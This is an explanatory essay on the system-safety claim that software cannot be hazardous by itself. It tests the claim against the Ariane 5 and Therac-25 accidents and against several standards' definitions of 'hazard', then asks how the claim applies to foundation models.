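# Can software be hazardous on its own? The system-safety claim and foundation models

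## What does the claim say?

Many practitioners of system safety hold that software cannot be hazardous by itself. They think a program contributes to an accident only through something else that acts on its output, such as a motor, a valve, a pilot or a company. System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies hazards and eliminates or controls them across a whole system, including the people who operate it and the organisations that run it. Its theory goes back to the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s, which had too many interacting parts for engineers to understand them one part at a time.

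Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has worked on software in safety-critical systems since about 1980. In a 2020 column for *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, she listed four misconceptions about software and safety. The first was "Software itself can be unsafe". The others were that reliable systems are safe, that engineers can usefully assess the safety of a component apart from its system, and that testing, simulation or formal verification (mathematical proof that a program matches its specification) can show software to be safe. She argues that the program itself is the wrong place to look for the danger, because in the hundreds of software-related accidents she had studied, she traced the trouble to unsafe requirements, meaning what people had asked the software to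 do, and almost never to code that failed to meet them.

### The basic terms

The claim uses ordinary words in specific senses. Leveson and Thomas (2018) define most of them in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that finds hazards by examining how each control action in a system could be unsafe. A *loss* is any outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The handbook's examples include death, injury, pollution, a failed mission, damage to a reputation and a leak of sensitive information.

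A *system* is a set of components that work together towards some goal. A *component* is one of its parts, which here will usually be a piece of software or a trained model. The analyst draws the *system boundary*, and Leveson and Thomas advise putting inside it whatever the designers have some control over. Everything outside is the *environment*. A component's *context* is everything around it, including the rest of the system, its users, the safeguards on it and the environment.

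A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. Suppose a chemical plant releases a toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the nearest town. Nobody is hurt, but the release is still a hazard because it would have killed people if the wind had been different. The plant's designers can control whether gas escapes, but they can't control the wind and may have had no say in the town's location. Because the definition assumes the worst outside conditions, whether a state counts as a hazard doesn't depend on luck, and engineers can focus on what they can change.

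Leveson and Thomas add two restrictions. First, a hazard must be a state worth preventing. "Aircraft in flight" does not count because flying is what aircraft are for, even though an aircraft in flight could have an accident in bad enough conditions. Second, a hazard must describe the system, not one of its parts. "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight" is a hazard, while "brake failure" and "hydraulic leak" are possible causes of hazards. An analyst who follows these rules will never list a hazard that belongs to a piece of software. Other fields define the word "hazard" differently, and not all of them follow these rules.

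### The control loop

Leveson explains the role of software with a diagram of a feedback loop. A *controller* issues commands that change the state of a *controlled process*. Actuators turn the commands into physical action, and sensors carry information back to the controller.

In a car with automatic emergency braking, the controlled process is the moving car, the controller is the braking software, the actuators are the brakes, and the sensors are a camera and a radar. The software's goal is to stop the car before it hits anything. To choose a command, it needs a current model of how fast the car is going, what is in front of it, and how far away that is. The software compares this model with the goal and either signals the brakes or does nothing. Then new sensor readings arrive and the cycle repeats.

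Now a pedestrian in dark clothes steps into the road at dusk, and the camera data do not distinguish her from the background. The software's model still shows an empty road, so the software sends no signal and the car keeps going. Perhaps no part has broken and the program has run as written. Leveson regards this as the most common pattern both in accidents that involve computers and in those that involve people. The controller gives or withholds a command in a way that would be right if the process were in a different state. A pilot who believes the aircraft is flying normally when it has stalled makes the same kind of mistake.

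In the terms above, the hazard is that the car fails to keep a safe distance from a person, and the loss is that person's injury. The designers count the two separately because they can't control whether the person jumps clear in time.

The car also has a driver, who can brake when the software does not, so it has two controllers, the software and a human. Leveson complains that engineers who talk about "cyber-physical systems" tend to forget the human. Even an "unmanned" aircraft usually has someone on the ground flying it. She prefers the term "cyber-human-physical systems", and she counts the social policies under which people use a system as part of its environment.

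### Three arguments inside one claim

Leveson has more than one reason for denying that software itself can be unsafe. It helps to consider them separately, because one could be wrong even if another is right.

The *energy argument* is that software, by its nature, cannot be unsafe. An old model treats accidents as uncontrolled releases of energy, and harm to life or property usually requires physical energy. Software is an abstraction that releases only bits and cannot catch fire or explode. In the example, the moving car causes the injury.

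According to the *context argument*, the same software can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, so the danger cannot be in the software alone. Leveson's example is the guidance software that worked safely on the Ariane 4 rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5. She makes a similar point about a gun. Someone who fires it in an empty desert, pointing it away from himself, harms nobody, but firing it the same way in a crowded shopping centre could harm people.

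The *isolation argument* is that someone who studies software apart from the process it controls can establish nothing about the safety of the whole system. Engineers can trace a system hazard down to the behaviour of particular components, but they cannot show that the system is safe by certifying each component separately. Leveson and Thomas reason that taking a system apart works when the parts behave the same alone as they do together, operate independently, have no feedback between them and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. Weight meets these conditions, so an engineer can weigh the parts of a machine and add up the results, but safety in a modern system full of software does not.

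Someone could reject the energy argument, for example because a leak of secrets is a loss that requires no explosion, and still accept the other two arguments. Someone could also accept that danger depends on context and still think that a good laboratory test of a component reveals something useful about it.

Leveson concedes that components can have hazards of their own. Her example is a valve in a car or an aircraft whose sharp edges could cut the person handling it. She objects that such hazards are usually not the interesting ones when the component is only part of the system under study. The sharp edges have nothing to do with the valve's role in a release of radiation from a power plant. This position is weaker than the energy argument, because it allows a component to be hazardous and adds only that engineers seldom need to care. The word "usually" leaves room for exceptions, and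 the objection does not apply when the component is itself the whole system of interest. The concession shows that the doctrine never quite ruled out component hazards, but it does not by itself extend to software, which has no edges.

### From a 1986 survey to the standards

Leveson had tied safety to the system long before the column. Her 1986 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, "Software safety: why, what, and how", described software safety as ensuring that software runs within its system without unacceptable risk. John McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, later put the claim in a shorter and more absolute form, writing in a tutorial paper that software "cannot be safe or unsafe of itself". McDermid (2002), in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*, argued that damage comes from an uncontrolled or unintended transfer of energy, or from a failure to contain harmful materials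 such as toxins, and that software neither holds much energy nor is a harmful material.

If software cannot be unsafe of itself, as his formula holds, it cannot be safe of itself either, though people often leave out this second half. Anyone who accepts the formula can therefore call a program safe only within a named system, as Leveson does when she calls the Ariane software safe in the Ariane 4 launcher.

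McDermid still expects engineers to analyze software. They first identify the system's hazards and pick out those to which software can contribute. For that software, they list "hazardous failure conditions", which could cause one of those system hazards either alone or together with other credible conditions. They then ask whether the software could produce such a condition while working exactly as specified, and whether it could do so through a plausible failure. So on McDermid's account, a software fault can be enough to cause a hazard, but the hazard is still a hazard of the system.

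Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, set out the order of work that goes with this view. Engineers describe the system and its intended environment, identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the consequences are, write safety requirements, and only then allocate those requirements to components, including software. A program's safety requirements therefore come from the system it is part of, and without a system there are none to allocate.

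Official documents vary more than the slogan suggests. The published summary of NASA's *Software Safety Standard* (2004) makes the isolation argument but not the energy argument. According to the summary, analysts have to look at all the components of a system, including its end user, because software "cannot be divorced from the system where it resides". The guidebook that NASA (2004) issued in the same year has a section headed "Hazardous and Safety-critical Software", and the heading, at least, follows the usage Leveson objects to.

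The most direct denial that software can be hazardous on its own comes from medicine. *Medical device software* (2009) is guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical equipment, on applying the medical industry's risk-management standard to software. It states that "software is not itself a hazard", though software may contribute to hazardous situations. The guidance also rules out managing software risk in isolation from the system. It describes two ways software can contribute to a hazardous situation. The specification may be wrong, so that the software responds to some input in a way nobody foresaw, or programmers may have coded it wrongly. Because software does not wear out and fail at random, the IEC considers the probability of such errors very hard to estimate, and recommends that manufacturers in most cases judge the risk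 by the severity of the harm alone.

This guidance adds no requirements to IEC 62304, the standard it accompanies, which governs how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. The standard's wording is milder. IEC's *Medical device software* (2006), the first edition, has a clause on analysing "software contributing to hazardous situations", but its introduction treated software as a possible contributing factor to a *hazard*. An amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), replaced that word with "hazardous situation", which it defines as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. The change puts software one step further from the hazard. The hazard might be an electric current or a drug already in the device, and the software contributes by bringing a patient into contact with it. The amendment also covers software that is a medical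 device in its own right, with no hardware of its own to control. Even for this software, the IEC requires further system-level work before the program goes into service.

*MIL-STD-882E* (2012), the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, treats a piece of software as an item that may "contribute to a hazard", much as it treats hardware, but assesses its risk differently. Its software provisions draw on an earlier departmental handbook and on NATO guidance about munitions. Under the central provision, which Whitford quotes in a tutorial, severity and probability are not enough for software, and assessors must instead consider the severity of the possible accident together with the degree of control that the software has over the hardware. In another presentation, Whitford lists the five grades of control, from most to least, as "autonomous", "semi-autonomous", "redundant fault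 tolerant", "influential" and "no safety impact". Two copies of one program could therefore receive different grades if one commanded a weapon directly and the other only advised a human operator. This procedure applies the context argument without relying on any doctrine about bits and energy.

### Why foundation models raise the question again

All these authors assume an engineer who knows what the software is for. That assumption does not fit a *foundation model*, or general-purpose AI model, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers train it on broad data, and other people then use it for many tasks that nobody specified in advance. It may also have *latent capabilities*, which are abilities its developers did not specify and may not have discovered, such as skill at finding security flaws in other people's programs. Developers add *safeguards*, which include training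 the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, restricting who may use it and monitoring what they do. But when a developer releases a model, the system it will join often does not exist yet, so nobody can take the step that Habli and colleagues put first, describing the system and its intended environment. One response is to keep the claim and assess each application once it exists, but this leaves nobody responsible for a danger that many applications may share. Another is to treat the model itself as hazardous because some abilities could lead to a loss in almost any setting. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson and Thomas's rule that a hazard must be a state worth preventing, since the developer set out to build a model with a broad range of abilities.

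## Which accidents support it?

If the context argument is right, the same program could be harmless in one system and cause a disaster in another. Accidents have come close to testing this at least twice. One destroyed a European rocket in 1996, and the other was a series of radiation overdoses in American and Canadian clinics between 1985 and 1987.

### Ariane 4 and Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 launcher flew normally for about 30 seconds, then swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and CNES, the French space agency, appointed a board of inquiry chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the accident to a single number that had grown too large for the memory the programmers had allotted to it.

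The number belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures which way the launcher is pointing and how it is moving. The main computer uses these measurements to steer by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these systems with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Their design, and the software in particular, came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

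Part of the software aligned the unit before launch by working out which way was down and where north lay. It assumed that the launcher was standing still, so its results were meaningless after lift-off. It kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a feature designed for earlier Arianes. If controllers halted the countdown in the last few seconds, the running alignment let them restart without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new one. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but it was kept for commonality. The board presumed that the engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

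While it ran, the alignment function calculated horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal speed that the unit senses. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Any larger value would cause an error, and the programmers had written no code to handle it. Ariane 4 gained horizontal speed too slowly for the value to reach the limit during those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast.

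The board timed the events from the command that ignited the main engine. Lift-off came about 7 seconds later. At 36.7 seconds the standby unit hit the limit and its computer shut down. The active unit, which had the same software and was sensing the same motion, shut down about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It received only a diagnostic pattern from the active unit, which it processed as flight data. This made the launcher appear to have veered off course, so the computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and began to break up at 39 seconds. The boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended. The alignment function was due to run for about eight more seconds.

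The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent. They reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or far from the limit. The board found no sign that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

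The shutdown was deliberate too. The specification required the supplier to make the processor stop after any such error. That requirement was meant for random hardware faults, which a spare unit can cover, but a design error is present in both units.

Leveson's 2004 article, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, classes the loss as a "system accident". On her reading, each component met its specification and the error lay in the design of the system. The board blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". The two accounts agree on what happened. Leveson's description fits the shutdown, which the specification required, better than it fits the unprotected conversion, which was an internal programming choice, although the project partners had made it jointly.

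### Therac-20 and Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a medical linear accelerator that treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built it after developing two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, with the French company CGR.

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, government files and correspondence. Leveson points out in a later account, *Medical Devices*, that no authority ever officially investigated them. The evidence is therefore patchier than it is for Ariane. For example, a single programmer wrote the software, and Leveson and Turner could find out nothing about his background.

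X-ray treatment needs a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment does, because the cone-shaped filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs most of them. A turntable puts a target and this filter in the beam for X-ray treatment, or magnets that spread the electrons over a safe area for electron treatment. The main danger is a beam at X-ray strength while the turntable is in the wrong position.

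AECL and CGR had based the Therac-20 on an accelerator that hospitals already used without a computer. They kept its protective circuits and its mechanical interlocks, which physically prevent the beam from coming on in an unsafe set-up. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and chose not to duplicate all of this hardware, so the machine relied mostly on software to check that it was in a safe state. The two machines' programs were not identical, but they shared a flaw because both grew out of the Therac-6 software and AECL's engineers reused Therac-20 routines for the Therac-25's electron mode.

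A software error in the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine caused an accident on 21 March 1986 at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. An experienced operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, saw her mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electron and pressed return through the remaining fields, all in less than eight seconds. The program ran several tasks at once. One had already looked up the beam settings for X-rays and begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. That task was supposed to check for edits while it waited, but after the first of several short delays it cleared the flag that enabled the check, so it missed later changes. Another task read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the electron position. The program never checked that the beam settings matched the turntable position, so the beam came on at X-ray strength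 with the turntable set for electrons.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which none of the hospital's documentation properly explained. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation requested. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The reading was low because the radiation had saturated the detectors. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations put the actual dose at between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second over an area about a centimetre across. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The patient died five months later. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction with another patient, who died three weeks afterwards. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until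 they could produce the message at will, and they found that it depended on typing speed.

News of this reached the University of Chicago, where students were learning radiation therapy on a Therac-20. Leveson and Turner report that its fuses blew and its breakers tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found by experiment that certain ways of editing the screen blew the fuses, and that the cause was the Tyler bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner call the error "just a nuisance" on that machine.

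Leveson and Turner count six overdoses from the eleven Therac-25s that AECL had installed. The shared flaw accounts for the two in Tyler. A different programming error explains the last one, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a one-byte counter to signal that it still had to check the turntable, with zero meaning that no check was necessary. Because a byte cannot hold a number above 255, the counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass, and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command during one of those passes. Nobody could establish which errors, if any, caused the other three overdoses.

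Three of the six patients died from the overdose or its complications, though the man in Yakima already had terminal cancer. A fourth died of her cancer, and the autopsy found that the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a replacement had she lived. The other two survived, one with minor disability and the other in constant pain and without the use of an arm.

AECL proposed to correct the code. After the 1987 accident, the US Food and Drug Administration decided that this was not enough, and Leveson and Turner quote its demand for a hardware interlock on the turntable. In effect, the agency was telling AECL to put back some of the hardware protections that had made the same flaw harmless on the Therac-20. But thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

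### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how dependably something does what its specification requires, and safety is freedom from losses. A machine can be reliable without being safe, although it is easy to assume that one that always works as intended can't hurt anybody.

In her *Communications of the ACM* column, Leveson uses the gun example to challenge this assumption. The gun is as likely to fire in the crowded mall as in the desert, so it is equally reliable in both, but it is safe only in the desert. In the mall, reliability is even a disadvantage, because a gun that jammed would harm nobody.

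The Ariane 5 launcher was lost because its inertial units shut down as specified. The standby unit was meant to make the system more reliable. Duplication protects against random part failures, but Leveson argues that it is ineffective against accidents that arise from software. Unlike Ariane 5, the Therac-20 in Chicago was unreliable but safe, because it kept shutting down when students used it.

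The Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years without a known accident. During that time the operator became faster at the keyboard, until she could finish a correction within the eight seconds. So a system can become dangerous without any change to its software if the way people use it changes.

A reliability figure also did direct harm. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, AECL suspected a faulty microswitch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch arrangement and told hospitals that its analysis of the hazard rate showed an improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". A few months later, a patient in Yakima developed an unexplained striped burn. The hospital's physicist, quoted by Leveson and Turner, wrote that the staff did not believe the machine could have malfunctioned after such an improvement.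 Leveson and Turner suspect that the figure came from the failure rate of the switch. AECL's original safety analysis, in 1983, had excluded programming errors, yet it gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justification.

### How much the accidents prove

Both comparisons support the context argument, but in different ways. On Ariane 4 the software never failed, because the trajectory kept the number in range. On the Therac-20 the software failed repeatedly, but the hardware stopped the beam. Someone could fairly call the Therac routines dangerous and insist on protective hardware in any accelerator that used them. That judgement is about the software and holds across a whole class of machines, though whether it amounts to calling the software hazardous depends on the definition.

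Leveson's description of the inertial software as "perfectly safe" on Ariane 4 also needs some qualification. The board found that the designers had left horizontal bias unprotected without analysing or fully understanding what values it could take after lift-off. Ariane 4 had an adequate margin, but nobody had written down why, so nobody noticed when the reason stopped applying.

The best evidence for the isolation argument is in the tests that Ariane 5 passed. Engineers had tested the inertial unit on its own against heat, vibration and similar conditions, more severely than Ariane 5 required. In 1992 the project decided to use software models instead of the real units in its full flight simulations, partly because the units already counted as fully qualified. Lions and his colleagues accepted that the reasons were technically valid, but they still saw "a definite risk" in assuming that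 separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

The Therac-25 accidents also support the claim. Afterward, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the code. He found no path through the scanning and energy-selection functions that would make them malfunction, but Leveson and Turner report that the inspection could not give much confidence in them. AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions.

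These cases show that engineers could not establish that a component was safe by studying it alone, but they could still learn something about its dangers that way. The Ariane engineers had already found, by analysing the software, that the horizontal bias conversion could fail. From that analysis, they could have written that the unit shuts down if this value exceeds 32,767. The board wanted such a "declaration of limitation" to be mandatory for every mission-critical device, because someone could then have compared it with the Ariane 5 trajectory and seen the conflict. The board also concluded that a ground test of the unit by itself, using simulated signals from the predicted flight, would have exposed the failure, although producing those signals would have required knowledge of the system.

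The Therac flaws can be stated in the same form. If an operator changes the mode within eight seconds, the beam settings and the turntable position may disagree, and the program will not detect the mismatch. On every 256th pass, the program will skip the turntable check. An engineer could have derived both statements from the code, but nobody did, which is a fair objection. Hager and Borger found the first flaw by experimenting on real machines, and AECL found the second only after a patient had been burned.

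The statements leave out the harm. Someone reading only the code would see that two variables could disagree, but would have to know what the turntable is for to see that a patient might die. Any accelerator engineer knows what it is for without having heard of Tyler or its operator. Leveson could reply that this engineer is already considering the system, and that her argument concerns software studied without the process it controls. That seems right, but it makes her argument much narrower. Engineers who inspect a controller nearly always know what it controls but lack the details of the particular installation, and a list of conditions under which the program misbehaves is useful to them even before they have those details.

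The Therac-25 accidents also don't fit neatly with Leveson's claim that accidents stem from bad requirements and not from bad code. In 1993, Leveson and Turner described them as "fairly unique in having software coding errors involved". Her claim can still be defended, because an FDA reviewer found little sign that AECL had written any software specifications, and code can't violate requirements that don't exist. But this defense makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any coding error can be blamed on a missing requirement.

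Neither case tests the energy argument, because one ended in an explosion and the other in radiation burns. Leveson herself wrote in 2004 that accident models based on energy were becoming outdated, because lost or incorrect information can now cause unacceptable physical, scientific or financial losses.

Both programs were also narrow controllers. The inertial unit reported attitude and motion to one computer, and the Therac software set up and monitored one kind of machine. AECL's written specification may have been thin, but the program's purpose was clear. Engineers could therefore list the seven conversions that might fail, and one sentence can describe each flaw and its trigger. The method depends on knowing which outputs matter and what they act on, and the designers of both programs had settled this before anyone wrote the code.

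## Does the claim depend on how "hazard" is defined?

The claim depends partly on the definition, and engineers disagree about the word even within a single industry. *Hazard*, an entry in the lexicon of the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), collects definitions from the oil and gas industry. One defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of an agent, another as an object, physical effect or condition, and a third as a situation or event.

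To compare the definitions, suppose a language model can give expert help with making a toxic gas. Its developer has trained it to refuse, but determined users sometimes get round the refusals. Is the model a hazard?

### One model, four definitions

Leveson and Thomas count only states of a whole system as hazards, so they would list the model's ability as a possible cause of a hazard. The hazard itself would be something like "the chat service gives a user workable instructions for the gas". The developer does not control its users, so they belong to the environment, and the analyst has to assume the worst of them. The developer therefore can't defend the service by pointing out that nearly all its users are honest. The answer is less clear if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download. The developer has no control after that, and the model may be the whole system the developer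 has to analyse, in which case Leveson's objection to component hazards would not apply.

The broadest definition is in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which is written for people who draft other standards. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The source doesn't have to act directly or be sufficient alone, so the model qualifies. But so does nearly everything else, because ISO/IEC hold that all products and systems include hazards. Judging safety then depends mostly on estimating *risk*, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Drafters must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The guide's examples of users to consider are children, the elderly and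 people with disabilities. It is debatable whether a poisoner's plan is predictable in the same way.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies these definitions to the most capable general-purpose models. It treats a model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a "hazardous event", which the guide defines as an event that can cause harm. That seems to be the wrong category, because a capability lasts as long as the model does. "Hazard" fits it better, and the event would be someone obtaining the model's help or acting on it. An event also needs a time and a setting, but testers can find a capability before anyone has chosen a setting for the model.

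MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is more restrictive. A "causal factor" is a mechanism that triggers a hazard, and the hazard may then result in a mishap, the department's word for an accident. The department's stated purpose is to protect people and equipment from accidental harm, which includes harm from honest mistakes but not deliberate poisoning. If a technician asked the model how to store two chemicals and its bad advice led to a release of gas, the hazard would be in the storeroom and the advice would be a causal factor. AcqNotes, a guide to American defence procurement, adds that the hazards of artificial intelligence must go through the same assessment. Under this standard, the model can contribute to a hazard, but its ability to help a poisoner is a matter for another discipline.

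Chemical regulators treat hazard as a property of the chemical itself. The United Nations (2017) text of the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) refers "principally to the hazards arising from the intrinsic properties" of substances and mixtures. As UNITAR's *GHS Companion Guide* (2024) explains, classifiers compare the available data on a chemical with set criteria and put the result on a label. The toxic gas gets the same label whether it is in a crowded factory or a sealed cylinder in the desert. The GHS doesn't cover models, because a model is not a substance. By analogy, though, a model would be hazardous, because its ability is intrinsic to it, as toxicity is to the gas, and testers can measure that ability with no particular user in mind. The International Labour Organization's *Clarification on terminology* defines hazard as "the inherent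 potential to cause injury or damage to people's health", and a model meets that definition without any analogy. The analogy with chemicals is weak in one respect, because a gas poisons whoever breathes it, while the instructions a model gives harm nobody until a reader decides to follow them.

People using these different definitions could agree on every fact about the model and still answer differently, so the dispute is partly about words. The choice of definition also has practical consequences. Leveson and Thomas wrote for designers who can change the system they are working on. A chemical label goes with the drum to buyers the manufacturer has never met, which is useful because nobody can foresee every use. A developer that sells access to thousands of unknown businesses somewhat resembles the chemical manufacturer, and a definition that applies only once a system exists gives those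 businesses little warning.

### Does harm need energy?

The definitions also differ on what counts as harm, and the energy argument depends on that. Leveson and Thomas count a leak of sensitive information as a loss. If a program sends a patient's records to a stranger, the release is itself the loss, even though the program sent out only bits.

An accident in Leveson and Thomas's own handbook illustrates a similar point. A rental company in Washington State had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars were parked on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the devices. Nobody could drive the cars off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The harm came from immobile cars, with no explosion involved. The case also supports the context argument, because the same device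 was useful on land.

Guide 51 covers fewer kinds of loss than the handbook, since a leak or a traffic jam is not, on a natural reading, damage to health, property or the environment. It does admit more sources of harm than Leveson does. Its 1999 definition of harm was narrower still and began "physical injury", wording preserved in Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary. Guide 51's 2014 edition dropped "physical". Feakins and colleagues report that safety engineers increasingly count some psychological harm, which a chatbot could cause without being connected to any machinery.

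Even if the energy argument is applied only to bodily harm, engineers don't exempt software that only supplies information. Leveson's 1986 survey discussed such computers. In *MIL-STD-882E*, the second-highest grade of software control, "semi-autonomous", covers programs that command hardware but leave time for an independent safety mechanism to step in. It also covers programs that only display information, if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent or limit an accident. Only programs that neither control safety-significant hardware nor provide safety-significant information can receive the lowest grade, "no safety impact".

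Medical standards have the same feature. The IEC was interpreting ISO 14971, the risk-management standard, when it wrote that software is not itself a hazard. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, the standard's examples of hazards include electrical energy, thermal energy and incorrect information in manuals or on displays. The consultancy says the last example often confuses manufacturers, because incorrect information can't directly harm anyone. The example also makes the IEC's position odd, since a wrong dose on a screen would be a hazard but the program that displays it would not.

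The energy argument is right that software does not injure anyone directly. Something else, such as a motor or a reader, has to carry its output through to the harm. But this is the context argument again, and it doesn't depend on energy. It also covers the leaked records, which would have caused no loss if the program had sent them to the patient's own doctor. Defenders of the system-safety view could drop the energy argument without weakening their case much.

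### Four readings of the context argument

"The danger is not in the software alone" can mean several things, and a little notation separates them. Let H(c, e) be true when component c, placed in context e, produces a hazardous state, and false otherwise. Since the definition of a hazard already assumes the worst outside conditions, the contexts that matter here differ mainly in the rest of the system, including its hardware, its safeguards and who can reach the output. The claim could then mean any of the following:

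- (a) Some component is hazardous in one context and not in another. There is a c with H(c, e₁) true and H(c, e₂) false.
- (b) No component is hazardous in every context. For every c there is some e with H(c, e) false.
- (c) Nobody can declare a component safe from its own properties.
- (d) Nobody can infer anything about hazard from a component's own properties.

Reading (a) needs only one example, and the inertial software that was harmless on Ariane 4 and destroyed Ariane 5 provides it.

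Reading (b) is true but nearly trivial. Any program could run on a disconnected computer that erases the output before anyone sees it. H is false in that context, so no program is hazardous in every context. The same argument applies to a nerve agent in a container that nobody will ever open. Since (b) is also true of things that everyone calls hazardous, it doesn't distinguish software from them.

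Reading (c) follows from (a). An inspector who considers only the properties of the component must give the same answer for Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, because their inertial software was essentially the same. The correct answers differ, so the inspector is wrong about one of them. Calling the software "safe" without naming a context means that it is safe everywhere, and Ariane 5 is a counterexample. The proof shows that no such method works in general, which is slightly less than (c) claims. A program that produces no output might be safe anywhere, and an inspector could see that from the code, though the program would have little use.

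Reading (d) does not follow. Suppose two programs for a radiotherapy machine are identical except that one has the timing flaw from Tyler and the other has a correction, and neither has any other fault.

| | Machine relies on software checks | Machine also has protective circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Program with the flaw | hazardous | not hazardous |
| Corrected program | not hazardous | not hazardous |

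The top row makes (a) true, since the flawed program is hazardous on one machine and not on the other. But someone who knows which program a hospital runs can rule out this hazard if it is the corrected one, and knows to ask about the circuits if it is the flawed one. The component's properties determine the row, meaning the set of contexts in which it would be hazardous, and the context determines the column. The "declaration of limitation" that the Ariane board wanted from suppliers would have described a row before anyone knew which column applied.

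Engineers can also sometimes rank components without naming a context. The corrected program is no more dangerous than the flawed one in any machine and is safer in some, so it ranks as less dangerous. Reading (d) looks even weaker for foundation models, because a broad ability may be hazardous in a great many contexts.

Leveson's isolation argument needs only (c). It becomes (d) if one takes literally the statement that studying software apart from its process can establish "nothing" about safety, but the Therac example does not support a claim that strong.

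### Unable to be shown safe, or unable to be hazardous

McDermid's statement that software "cannot be safe or unsafe of itself" treats safety and danger alike, but it takes more evidence to show that a component is safe than to show that it is hazardous. Calling a component safe without naming a context is a claim about every context, so one bad context disproves it. Calling it hazardous may mean only that it behaves dangerously in some foreseeable context, which one example can establish. Laboratory tests can therefore reveal dangerous behaviours but cannot show that none remain, however many tests are run.

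The formula's claim about safety is reading (c), and the accidents support it well. Its claim about danger is correct if "unsafe of itself" means hazardous in every context, but that is reading (b), which is also true of nerve agents. The danger claim is wrong if it means that nobody can find anything dangerous in a program before knowing where someone will install it.

People easily go from accepting one half to accepting the other. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a blog post that its fellow Jeffrey Snover wrote after an MIT workshop on STAMP, the theory of accidents behind Leveson and Thomas's method. Snover argues that "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is a component of one. His advice is "Stop waiting for AI to be safe. Start building systems that are." This is good advice if (c) is true, because inspecting the model could not establish that the system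 is safe. But it does not follow that builders can use any model they like. ISO/IEC rank design changes that remove a hazard or reduce its risk above guards, and guards above instructions to the user, because experience shows that even well-designed guards can fail or be violated. A system built on a model without the dangerous ability would rely on fewer guards.

ISO/IEC also advise drafters not to use "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives, because readers may take them as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The helmet alone can't guarantee its wearer's safety, but "protective" still describes a property of the helmet.

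### Can a system be safe if nobody has said what unsafe would be?

David Manheim's 2023 post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, approaches the question through the meaning of "safe". He was writing for people outside the AI safety community who, he thought, misunderstood what it means to call an AI system safe. Engineers verify a product against requirements, so it must be possible for the product to fail. For example, they can rate a metal rod for a certain load, duration and temperature range, then pass or fail it for a given use according to what the larger system requires. Language models have no such specification, and Manheim concludes that without a standard, checking a model's safety is meaningless. Unless the company releasing a model states what people can safely use it for, verifies that it meets a relevant standard and warns them against other uses, he writes, "it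 is an unsafe model".

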